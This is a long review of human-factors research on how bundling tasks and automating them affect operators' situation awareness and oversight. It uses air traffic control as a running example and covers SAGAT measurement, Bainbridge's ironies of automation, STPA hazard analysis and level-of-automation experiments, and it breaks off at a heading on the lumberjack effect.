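# How Task Aggregation and Automation Affect Human Operators' Situation Awareness

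## Situation awareness, combined tasks and degrees of automation

Situation awareness means perceiving the elements of a changing system, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, apply the term to pilots, air traffic controllers, ships' officers, anaesthetists and others whose situations change whether or not they act.

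Task aggregation and automation can both affect what an operator knows about the situation. Task aggregation combines several subtasks into one composite task that somebody orders, carries out or reports as a whole. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as any device or system that does, wholly or partly, what a person used to do. The two are often introduced together, and both raise the concern that the operator will respond late or badly when the machine fails and the operator has to take over (the out-of-the-loop problem).

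### One job in four forms

An en-route air traffic controller directs aircraft between departure and arrival within a block of airspace called a sector. Suppose two airliners are flying at 27,000 feet on crossing tracks. US rules in 1997 required them to stay at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller spots the pair on the radar display, judges whether they will come too close, chooses a remedy, gives the instruction and checks that the pilot complies.

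These five subtasks resemble controllers' real work. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, drew up a hierarchy of controllers' goals from an existing task list, interviews with eight controllers then working as instructors, and videotapes of simulated traffic. The hierarchy has separate entries for assessing separation, determining the required change, issuing a clearance (the controller's instruction or permission to a pilot) and assessing whether the aircraft conforms to it.

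A controller who does the job by hand sees or hears something at every step and can reconsider at any point. For example, the controller tells one pilot by radio to descend to 26,000 feet, listens to the pilot read the instruction back, and watches the altitude fall on the display.

The controller could instead make all the same decisions in advance and issue them as a single clearance, rather than turning the aircraft, looking, and later sending it back to its route. The clearance would tell the pilots to turn behind the other aircraft, rejoin the route once past it, and report when established. This is aggregation without automation, since the pilots do the flying and no machine need be involved. The controller could also send the clearance with one keystroke over a data link, a digital message channel to the cockpit. A machine would then transmit the clearance but still make none of the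 decisions.

Automation can instead take over one step and leave the rest unchanged. For example, a conflict probe is a program that projects the aircraft's paths and flags pairs that will pass too close, so the controller no longer has to judge this. The controller still chooses the remedy, speaks to the pilot and watches the descent as separate steps.

Finally, all five steps can be bundled and automated. Software on the ground detects the conflict, computes a new path, sends it to the aircraft and monitors the result. The controller gets a one-line report that the conflict was resolved, or no report. Researchers have designed systems close to this, in which the controller joins in a routine conflict only when the automatic solution would cause a long delay or a drastic change of altitude.

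The fully bundled and automated version of the job differs from the manual version in two ways at once. If controllers understand less in the automated version, the reason might be that software made the choices or that one report replaced five separate events, and comparing only these two versions cannot show which. The single order and the conflict probe can help separate these explanations because each changes mainly one thing. A system that did all five steps but stopped after each for the controller's consent would also help, since it would be heavily automated but hardly bundled.

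Task aggregation and automation are hard to separate in practice because automation tends to change the surrounding work. Lee and Seppelt point out in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that, besides relieving operators of a task, automation changes the structure of the remaining tasks and the feedback operators receive.

### What the controller knows at each level

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels. At level 1, perception, the controller knows each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading, speed and clearance, and whether the pilot read that clearance back correctly. At level 2, comprehension, the controller understands what these facts mean together, for example that two airliners are at the same altitude on crossing tracks and the distance between them is shrinking towards the legal minimum. At level 3, projection,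 the controller can predict where both aircraft will be in five minutes, and whether a descent to 26,000 feet would put one of them in the way of a third.

The levels of situation awareness are less distinct than their numbering suggests. Endsley and Rodgers' list of information needs classes the time until an aircraft reaches its assigned altitude as comprehension, although it is a prediction. People also do not always start at the lowest level. A controller who already expects a conflict will look for the altitudes that confirm it.

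Awareness is also separate from the ability to decide well. A trainee may see what is happening and not know what to do about it, while a skilled expert who misunderstands the situation will make the wrong decision. Operators must also maintain their awareness. Endsley and Rodgers cite a near collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011 in which the controller had recognised the possible conflict, but then became absorbed in secondary tasks and neither checked on it again nor mentioned it to the relief controller. One pilot avoided the collision with a last-minute manoeuvre that injured 24 people.

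*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares Endsley's model with two alternatives. The perceptual cycle model treats awareness as a continuing process in which expectations direct a person's search and the findings revise those expectations. The distributed model treats awareness as a property of the whole system, spread over people and equipment that each hold different but compatible parts. On the distributed view, a controller who has forgotten an altitude has lost little if the display still holds it. This is a sensible way to describe a control room on a normal day, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the controller could take over from the software, which depends on the controller's own knowledge.

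### How researchers measure it

Researchers cannot observe situation awareness directly, and the best-supported method for measuring it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks the operator about the situation, and compares the answers with the simulator's record.

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, used a version of this technique with 20 working controllers at the Atlanta en-route centre. The controllers watched re-creations of 14 real incidents in which aircraft had come closer than the rules allowed. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the loss of separation and stopped twice, two minutes before the loss and at the moment it occurred. At each stop, the controller received a map of the sector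 with no aircraft on it and had to mark every aircraft, fill in details such as altitude and speed, and say which pairs had lost or would lose separation and which aircraft had not yet completed a clearance.

| What the controllers had to report | Average score |
|---|---|
| Aircraft present | 67.1% |
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |
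| Pairs with a separation problem | 86.2% |
| Aircraft with an unfinished clearance | 23.2% |

The scores for altitude, heading and speed cover only the aircraft that a controller had placed on the map, so they overstate knowledge of the traffic as a whole. Even so, the controllers knew far more about which pairs of aircraft had separation problems than about the flight data needed to identify those problems. They might have identified the problems and then forgotten the data. Endsley and Rodgers thought it more likely that the scores showed what the controllers had paid attention to, since people actively working a simulation can usually recall such details. This explanation fits the finding that as the number of aircraft rose, accuracy fell on most questions but not on separation problems.

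Controllers scored lowest on the last step of the running example, checking that an aircraft does as instructed. But they were watching a recording of someone else's work and had not given the instructions themselves. Endsley and Rodgers suggested that this resembles the controller's position under heavy automation. The study had no second group actively controlling the same traffic, so it cannot show that watching lowered the scores. The 86.2% is probably too high, because pairs that a controller named wrongly did not count against the score, and every re-creation contained a loss of separation, which the controllers may have come to expect.

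One limit of SAGAT is that it needs a situation that can be paused, which rules out most real work, as Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. They tried brain-signal recordings as a measure that does not interrupt the task. SAGAT also tests what people remember, so a controller who has not memorised an altitude but could find it on the screen in half a second scores as unaware of it. The interruptions could also change how people work, but Endsley reported two studies of that possibility in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and concluded that the questions were not intrusive.

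Self-rating is easier to administer. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention, their spare attention and their understanding of the situation. The score is understanding minus demand plus spare attention. SART can be used after both real and simulated operations, and it captures how confident and how stretched operators felt. But operators cannot account for an aircraft they never noticed when they rate themselves. A good outcome may also raise ratings given afterwards, and because the formula includes demand, a change in workload can change the score even when operators' knowledge stays the same.

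The remaining approach is to infer awareness from performance, on the assumption that a controller who resolved a conflict in good time must have understood it. This inference is weakest in very safe systems, where errors are rare. US en-route centres recorded 430 losses of separation due to controllers in 1993 while handling 37,170,000 aircraft, or about one for every 86,000. Controllers with an incomplete picture almost certainly get through many shifts without incident. The inference can also be circular, when lost awareness is used to explain an error and that error is the only evidence that awareness was lost.

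Studies that measure situation awareness and performance separately find a link between them, but it is too weak for performance to serve as a measure of awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association. Researchers commonly go further and assume that awareness is a critical cause of performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) examined that assumption in another meta-analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*. Pooled figures in this field deserve a close look, because at least one published average was inflated by including only positive, statistically significant correlations.

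### Stages and levels of automation

"One step automated" is imprecise, since a machine can do more or less of a step. The National Research Council set out a ten-level scale for automating decisions. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It then offers a full set of options (2), a short list (3) or a single suggestion (4). At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 it acts by itself and informs the person afterwards, either always (7), if asked (8) or if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts by itself and ignores the person.

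The top of this scale mixes how much of the work the machine does with how much the person is told about it. Between levels 7 and 10, the machine's share of the work barely changes, but the amount the person is told does, and that is partly a question of reporting and so of aggregation. The council also warned that the levels are qualitative and relative, so a move from 4 to 5 need not equal a move from 8 to 9.

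The council put information and action on scales of their own. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the scheme the form that most later studies use, with four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a lower or higher level. The controller's job divides among them like this:

| Stage | Subtask | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Spotting the pair | The display highlights aircraft that may matter | The display hides all the others |
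| Analysing information | Judging separation | The computer estimates the time until the aircraft meet | The computer turns that time into a priority score |
| Choosing | Picking a remedy | The computer lists the options | The computer selects one without asking |
| Acting | Giving the instruction | The controller speaks the clearance | Software transmits it |

The table has no row for checking the result because checking is a second round of gathering and analysing. A conflict probe automates much of the analysis but none of the choosing or acting. An experimenter can therefore vary one stage at a time, as in the thesis *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*. Its 72 participants controlled traffic with a collision-detection system that automated the gathering, the analysis, the choice or the action.

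The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four stages. It rises when the machine takes on another stage or does more within one. The best-known claim about it, the lumberjack effect, is that a higher degree helps more in routine operation and hurts more when the automation fails. The degree doesn't measure how many steps the person commands, or is told about, at one time. Of two systems with the same degree, one may report each step as it happens while the other reports only the end.

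### Other names for aggregation

Few researchers use the term "task aggregation", and most of the relevant evidence appears under other terms. Some comes from work on task partitioning, which concerns how to divide a job into pieces and who gets each piece. Much more comes from work on function allocation, which concerns which parts of the work people do and which parts machines do. Lee and Seppelt list function allocation among the approaches to designing automation. Designers of systems for directing several vehicles at once borrow the term "play" from team sports to describe a named composite task that an operator can order as a whole and adjust in its parts. The pass-behind manoeuvre would be a play if the controller could call it up by name and change only the size of the turn.

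None of these labels matches aggregation exactly. In a function allocation study, a step typically moves from the person to the machine. This may or may not change how many steps the person sees as one, and the write-up often does not treat that number as a variable. To use such a study as evidence about aggregation, one has to check its procedure for what the operators ordered, what appeared on their screens between the order and the result, and at which points they could still have changed something.

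## Why bundling and delegation could weaken understanding: theory and hazard analysis

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the best-known argument that automation can leave operators unable to help when it fails. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them by automating every task a machine can do. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them in that work.

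The tasks left to the operator are usually watching the automation and taking over if it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies of operators moving a process to a new setting. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the process moved smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. A skilled operator who has only been watching may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swings. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

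Operators lose knowledge as well as skill. According to Bainbridge, people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they remember little of what they hear only in a classroom. They also need time to work out what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, building up predictions and decisions about it rather than memorising readings. Someone who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry has none of this preparation.

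Monitoring is no easier, because vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can signal a problem, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer also weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. These results can mislead, because automatic control may compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is beyond control.

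Bainbridge concludes that if operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work at a speed and with methods and criteria they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace the sequence back to the point where the disagreement begins. When tasks are aggregated, a single report on the whole sequence makes this tracing harder because it omits the intermediate results.

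Bainbridge ran no new experiment, and the evidence for the argument is uneven. The claim about vigilance rested on many laboratory studies. Bainbridge was forecasting when warning that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those who had run plants by hand. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, but that is a single anecdote. The argument applies most strongly to very reliable systems, because operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

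### Which causes apply to bundling alone

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris named three causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, which they also studied in an experiment. Operators who monitor a machine become less vigilant, partly because they come to trust it. They process information passively because they receive decisions instead of making them. Automation also often gives them poorer feedback, or feedback in a less useful form.

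Some of these causes could operate without automation, as the single clearance to pass behind another aircraft shows. The most obvious is poorer feedback. The controller gets one long readback and, some minutes later, a report that the aircraft is back on its route, instead of a readback and a look at the display for each turn.

A small missing cue can lead people to act wrongly even when they have full control and nothing has been automated. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual on finding hazards in complex systems, describes one informal case, a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking even though they were the same pedals used in the real aircraft. The real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and for longer.

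Bundling alone should have less effect on active processing, because the controller still works out the whole manoeuvre and may have to think harder to do so in advance. But the controller then has no decision to make for several minutes, and so has less reason to reconsider the plan. The effect on vigilance probably depends on the rest of the job. It may be greater for someone who supervises a single long sequence than for a controller who has a dozen other aircraft to direct.

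If this is right, better feedback should repair most of the harm from bundling alone, without changing who makes the choices. When the choices are automated, the operator should lose some understanding even if they see every step, because they have not done the thinking. Experiments that vary bundling and automation separately could test both predictions.

### Delegating a task or a function

Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard, who worked on cooperation between air traffic controllers and software, compared two ways of giving work to a machine. If a person hands over a whole task or subtask, the person and the machine (or its designer) need to divide the job into the same pieces. Delegating a function, a limited piece of work within the person's own plan, is less demanding for the person, but it works only if the person delegates explicitly and the machine has the plan.

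In the example of the two crossing airliners, a designer might define a conflict as a pair of aircraft, while the controller might see one problem involving three, because a third aircraft below makes a descent unwise. If the controller hands over the pair as a complete task, the software could solve it correctly and still disrupt the controller's plan for the third aircraft. If the controller instead decides that one airliner will pass behind the other and asks the software only to calculate when that airliner can turn back, the controller and the software do not need the same definition of a conflict.

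This suggests that the boundaries of a composite task can matter as much as its size. A large composite task that fits the controller's plan may be easier to follow than a small one that cuts across it. But delegating a function adds work, because the controller has to express the plan in a form the software can use. To address this, Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) used an experiment to define what controllers and software needed to have in common, designed a shared workspace to support their cooperation, and asked professional controllers to evaluate the principles (*Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*). Handing over whole tasks may also work well where everyone already divides the job in the same way, as with a fixed checklist.

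### The case for grouping steps

Some of the studies that Bainbridge reviewed found benefits from handing work to automation. In one, pilots reported planning more with the autopilot on when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed them from continuous control to think about other things. When conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, however, the pilots reported planning less deeply with the autopilot on, presumably because it was dealing with those conditions. In another study, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. Delegation seems to help most when the operator is busy.

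Grouping steps by goal could free attention in the same way. Thomas (2018), in *STPA intro*, a set of training slides, says that human minds manage complexity through abstraction and hierarchy. A pilot can think about climbing without thinking separately about each change in pitch and thrust. If controllers already think in terms of conflicts, as Endsley and Rodgers' results suggest, six messages about the steps in resolving a conflict may mostly distract them. A controller who receives one message instead might know less about that pair of aircraft and more about the rest of the sector. An experiment that measures awareness of only the automated task would miss this gain.

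Bainbridge warns that an interface that is ideal in normal conditions can camouflage the start of abnormal ones. She also wonders how much operators will learn about a process if the display presents it so well that they don't have to think about it. Operators therefore need to be able to see the details within a group, and they need a reason to look at the right moment. Providing that reason is harder, because a summary that omits the early signs of trouble gives them no cause to look further.

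### Noticing an error

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer collects cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues say monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Reporting only at the end of a composite task delays the cues and may also hide them.

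We can use signal detection theory to estimate the effect of bundling. Suppose each report gives the operator a noisy impression of whether something is wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions with and without an error, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 1 and the operator raises the alarm whenever the impression falls on the error side of the midpoint between the two averages, the operator will catch 69% of errors and raise false alarms in 31% of error-free runs. If the operator properly combines four independent reports of equal quality, d′ doubles to 2, and these rates become 84% and 16%. Bundling removes this improvement if the final report contains only as much evidence as one of the four. If the final report combines all the evidence, the improvement remains, but the operator receives the evidence later.

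The theory also explains why attentive operators might miss the failures of a reliable machine. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains an error. An operator who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad should intervene only when the evidence is at least 999 times as likely with an error as without one. If a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about one. Operators who have seen hundreds of correct runs, and who get blamed for needless interruptions, may reasonably demand more evidence than the designer would like.

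### Acting in the time available

Noticing an error doesn't help if the operator can't act on it. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervention can succeed only if the overseer has the authority, skill and understanding to act, and a workable action exists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. They argue that a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander can undermine the overseer's self-control.

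These conditions must hold at the same time. An operator might be able to stop a sequence while it runs but learn what went wrong only after it has finished. After the first chance to learn of an error, the operator needs enough time to notice it, understand it and act before it is too late to correct.

An invented example shows how much the timing of reports can matter. Software resolves the conflict between the two airliners in six 20-second steps: it identifies the conflict, chooses a new altitude, checks that the aircraft can reach it, composes the message, sends it, and confirms that the descent has begun. At step 2, the software overlooks a third aircraft at 26,000 feet and chooses that altitude. The descending airliner will come too close to the third aircraft 150 seconds after the sequence begins. The controller needs 5 seconds to notice a report, 20 to understand the problem, and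 15 to correct it.

| | Report after every step | One report at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Software makes the error | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Controller can first learn of it | 40 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Controller has corrected it | 80 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Aircraft come too close | 150 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Result | 70 seconds to spare | 10 seconds too late |

If the software reports after every step, the controller corrects the error before the message is sent, but if it reports only at the end, the aircraft is already descending when the controller learns of the error. The table assumes that the controller understands the problem equally fast in both cases, an assumption that probably favours the single report. If the controller needs 45 seconds to work out which of the six steps went wrong, the correction comes 35 seconds too late.

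Reporting only after steps 3 and 6 would also work, leaving 50 seconds to spare with a third as many messages. The controller needs to see the chosen altitude and the traffic near it in these reports, so a message saying "step 2 complete" would not help.

Bainbridge drew a similar conclusion about whole plants. If a process can safely keep running for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is possible. If failures develop within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process. When failures develop at speeds between these two, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they need little thought.

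### Weighing routine gains against rare losses

Bundling saves a little attention on every successful run but may cause a large loss on a rare failure. Let *g* be the gain from bundling on a successful run, *L* the extra loss it causes when a run goes wrong, and *p* the probability that a run goes wrong. The expected value of bundling is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, so bundling is worthwhile on average if *p* is below the break-even rate of *g*/(*g* + *L*).

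To continue the invented example, suppose each report takes 3 seconds to read, so reading one report instead of six saves 15 seconds per run. Suppose an uncorrected error does harm equivalent to 300,000 seconds of controllers' work, or about 83 hours. Controllers catch 80% of errors in time when they get a report after each step. They still catch 20% when they get one report at the end, because some errors take longer to do harm. Bundling therefore raises the chance of the full harm by 60 percentage points whenever an error occurs, so *L* is 180,000 seconds. The break-even rate is 15 divided by 180,015, or about one failure in 12,000 runs.

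The result depends heavily on how well controllers monitor. If bored controllers catch only 30% of errors even with a report after each step, bundling adds only a 10% chance of the full loss. The break-even rate then rises to about one failure in 2,000 runs, so bundling is acceptable on a less reliable system. Removing reports that controllers don't read sacrifices little protection. In that case, improving the reports may be better than either keeping them as they are or dropping them.

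It also takes many runs to show that a system is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 12,000 runs, a designer would need about 36,000 independent runs without a failure.

The same formula applies to the degree of automation. If a higher degree doubles both the routine gain and the loss on failure, the break-even rate stays the same, so the lumberjack effect alone does not show that a designer should automate less. An average also does not show who bears the loss. In this example, the controller saves time while the passengers bear most of the risk.

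### STPA and the controller's job

The break-even calculation can only include failures that someone has already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding possible failures, including accidents in which every component works as designed. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and gave the order to fire a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software carried out the pilot's order by selecting and firing a live missile instead. Apparently nobody had known that it could do this.

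STPA represents a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller's beliefs about the process are its process model, and its rules for choosing commands are its control algorithm. A human controller's process model is their mental model, so it is close to situation awareness, except that a process model can be wrong.

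The analysis has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow. The analyst then draws the control loops, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out why a controller might give them. Leveson and Thomas say a command can be unsafe in only four ways, which the table below applies to the running example. When the controller does the job by hand, the commands are instructions to pilots. Once software does all five subtasks, the controller's main command is to override the software.

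| How the command can be unsafe | Instruction to a pilot, by hand | Override of the software |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | Two airliners converge at 27,000 feet and neither gets an instruction | The software chooses an occupied altitude and the controller lets it continue |
| The controller gives it when it creates a hazard | The controller sends an airliner down to an occupied altitude | The controller cancels a correct solution and the original conflict remains |
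| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The descent starts too late to create 1,000 feet of separation | The controller cancels the descent after it has begun |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | An airliner turns back to its route before it has passed behind the other | The controller suspends the software but restarts it before the traffic is safe |

The last row applies only to commands that have a duration, so it uses a turn and a suspension instead of a descent.

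The analyst then looks for causes. A controller may hold a false belief because feedback is wrong, late or absent, or because the controller ignores or misreads correct feedback. Leveson and Thomas also say that a common flaw in decision rules is to assume that an earlier command worked. They say this matters most when no feedback shows whether it did. A controller who sends a bundled command and receives no further feedback is in this position.

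Comparing four versions of the job shows which information disappears, and why.

| What the controller needs to know | By hand | One combined clearance | Software that reports each step | Software with one final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the remedy is safe | The controller worked it out | The controller worked it out | The report can show it | Missing |
| What the pilot agreed to do | A readback of each instruction | One readback of the whole clearance | The report can show it | Missing |
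| Whether the aircraft is complying | The controller checks between instructions | On the display, with nothing to prompt a check | The report can show it | On the display, with nothing to prompt a check |
| Whether the conflict is over | On the display | The pilot's final report | The software's final report | The software's final report |

Bundling alone removes the controller's prompt to check compliance. The controller loses the reason for the remedy and the content of the pilot's agreement only when software both makes the choice and reports nothing until the end. The display still shows the aircraft's altitude in every version, so an audit of the equipment would find no altitude feedback missing, even though the controller has lost the occasion to look at it.

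In the resulting accident scenario, the software chooses 26,000 feet without accounting for the third aircraft. The controller sees no sign of the choice, believes the software is resolving the conflict safely, and does not override it. An analyst can turn this scenario into a design requirement that the controller see the chosen altitude and the nearby traffic before the software sends the message. The requirement would still apply if the airliners carried collision-avoidance equipment, because analysts using STPA consider the worst case and do not assume that other safeguards will work.

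### Extending STPA to people and teams

Basic STPA uses the same kind of control loop for people and machines, and gives little guidance on why a person would believe something false. *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a collaboration between General Motors and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used a more detailed model of the human controller. The model separates beliefs about the current state of the process, how the process behaves, and the environment. It also covers how people update these beliefs and use them to choose an action.

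These distinctions help separate the effects of bundling from those of automation. A controller who receives only a final report may not know the current state, such as which altitude the software has assigned. More frequent reports would help with this. Even a controller who sees every step may not know how the software behaves, such as what it does when a pilot refuses an instruction. More frequent reports might not help here, and training or a simpler design could be needed.

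France (2017), in a master's thesis at MIT, developed this approach into a method for finding out why an unsafe action might seem reasonable to the person taking it. France used it to compare how four versions of an automated parking system, at different levels of automation, would affect safety through the driver's behaviour. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, applied the same method to pilots' control of pitch during stall recovery, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident. This shows that the method can organise a known case, but not that an analyst would have found the same causes beforehand.

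A second line of work deals with several controllers who share a job. *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) sets out a framework for describing how people and machines coordinate, change authority and help one another. Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis (2024) developed the framework into a method called STPA-Teaming. Analysts use it to look for unsafe combinations of commands as well as unsafe single commands, and to examine gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

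All four can occur in the air traffic example. There is a gap if the controller and the software each leave a conflict to the other, and an overlap if they send the same airliner to different altitudes. A transfer can go wrong if the software hands back a half-finished manoeuvre without showing which instructions it has already sent. There is a mismatch if the controller is responsible for the outcome but can't cancel the message. Citing earlier research, Bainbridge had made the related point that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

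Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* used a version of STPA called STPA-Coordination to examine missions with several drones, where observers had seen poor communication and confusion about roles. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) used STPA to look for ways people could lose control of systems that contain AI. They worked with a simple control loop and left systems with multiple AI agents for later work.

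### What a hazard analysis can establish

STPA can identify a possible cause and suggest a change that would remove it, but it does not estimate how often the cause occurs. This is partly deliberate. Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional methods treat failures as random events with stable probabilities, and that software and people do not behave this way. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that the assumptions about accident causes behind older tools, including standard probabilistic risk assessment, are no longer complete.

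That is a good reason not to invent a probability for a system nobody has built yet. But without probabilities, analysts cannot use STPA to decide whether a particular bundle is worth its risk. A design with four listed scenarios could be more dangerous than one with ten if those four happen more often. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more. This supports using it to search for hazards, although the claim comes from the method's own developers and does not show how common the extra scenarios are.

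Completeness is also difficult in practice. In *STPD*, a proposal to extend STPA, Harel (2026) objects that analysts cannot realistically list every unsafe command, because a system's possible states multiply as it grows. Harel is a consultant promoting an alternative, but Kopeikin faced the same difficulty with combinations of commands and used an algorithm to group similar cases and keep their number manageable. The analyst therefore has to aggregate too, and may overlook a hazard that appears only in the individual cases within a group.

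## Laboratory experiments on how much is automated

Experiments can supply some of the numbers that a hazard analysis leaves out. In a typical experiment, people do a simulated task with varying amounts of help from a machine. The researchers then make the machine fail and measure return-to-manual performance, which is how quickly and accurately people do the task without it.

### Endsley, Kiris and Kaber

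In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. After the program failed, people with lower situation awareness also took longer to decide. Those who had kept an intermediate amount of control had higher situation awareness and decided faster than those under full automation. Endsley and Kiris proposed three causes and thought the most likely was that people had been receiving decisions instead of making them.

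The next experiment had more complicated results. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) summarises it, and *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) gives the full account. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for boxes that reached the deadline. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

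The researchers divided the work into four functions and assigned each to the person, the computer or both. Their ten levels of automation differ from the National Research Council's ten.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting one | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
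| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
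| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. The other two trials stopped three times for SAGAT questions.

While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where the computer helped carry out the student's choices. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate the options. The fewest boxes reached the deadline under the rigid system and automated decision making, and the most did under manual control.

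After a failure, students recovered more slowly and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making. At both levels, they queued boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley suggested that students who were planning ahead stopped attending to the current situation, including the failure.

Students generated and selected the options themselves under both action support and batch processing. Under action support they selected one box at a time, while under batch processing they committed to several at once. The slower recovery under batch processing might therefore come from task aggregation. It might also come from automation, because the computer carried out the whole queue.

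The results for situation awareness contradicted the usual theory. Differences were significant only on the questions about comprehension. Students understood the boxes' priorities and completion status best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared in the selection. Even students who only watched understood both better than students who controlled everything by hand. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students having more time to look when they had less to do.

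Automated decision making thus produced some of the best comprehension and some of the worst recovery. The questions may have covered the boxes well but missed what a person needs in the first seconds of a takeover, such as noticing that the computer has stopped. The experiment also measured comprehension and recovery in separate trials. With 30 students and ten levels, each level averaged only six trials with failures, so the ranking of individual levels is not very reliable.

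In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) later combined different levels of automation with adaptive automation, in which the computer's share of the work changes during operation. People again had better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. Higher degrees of automation improved routine performance but had no consistent effect on performance after a failure.

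### Testing the lumberjack effect

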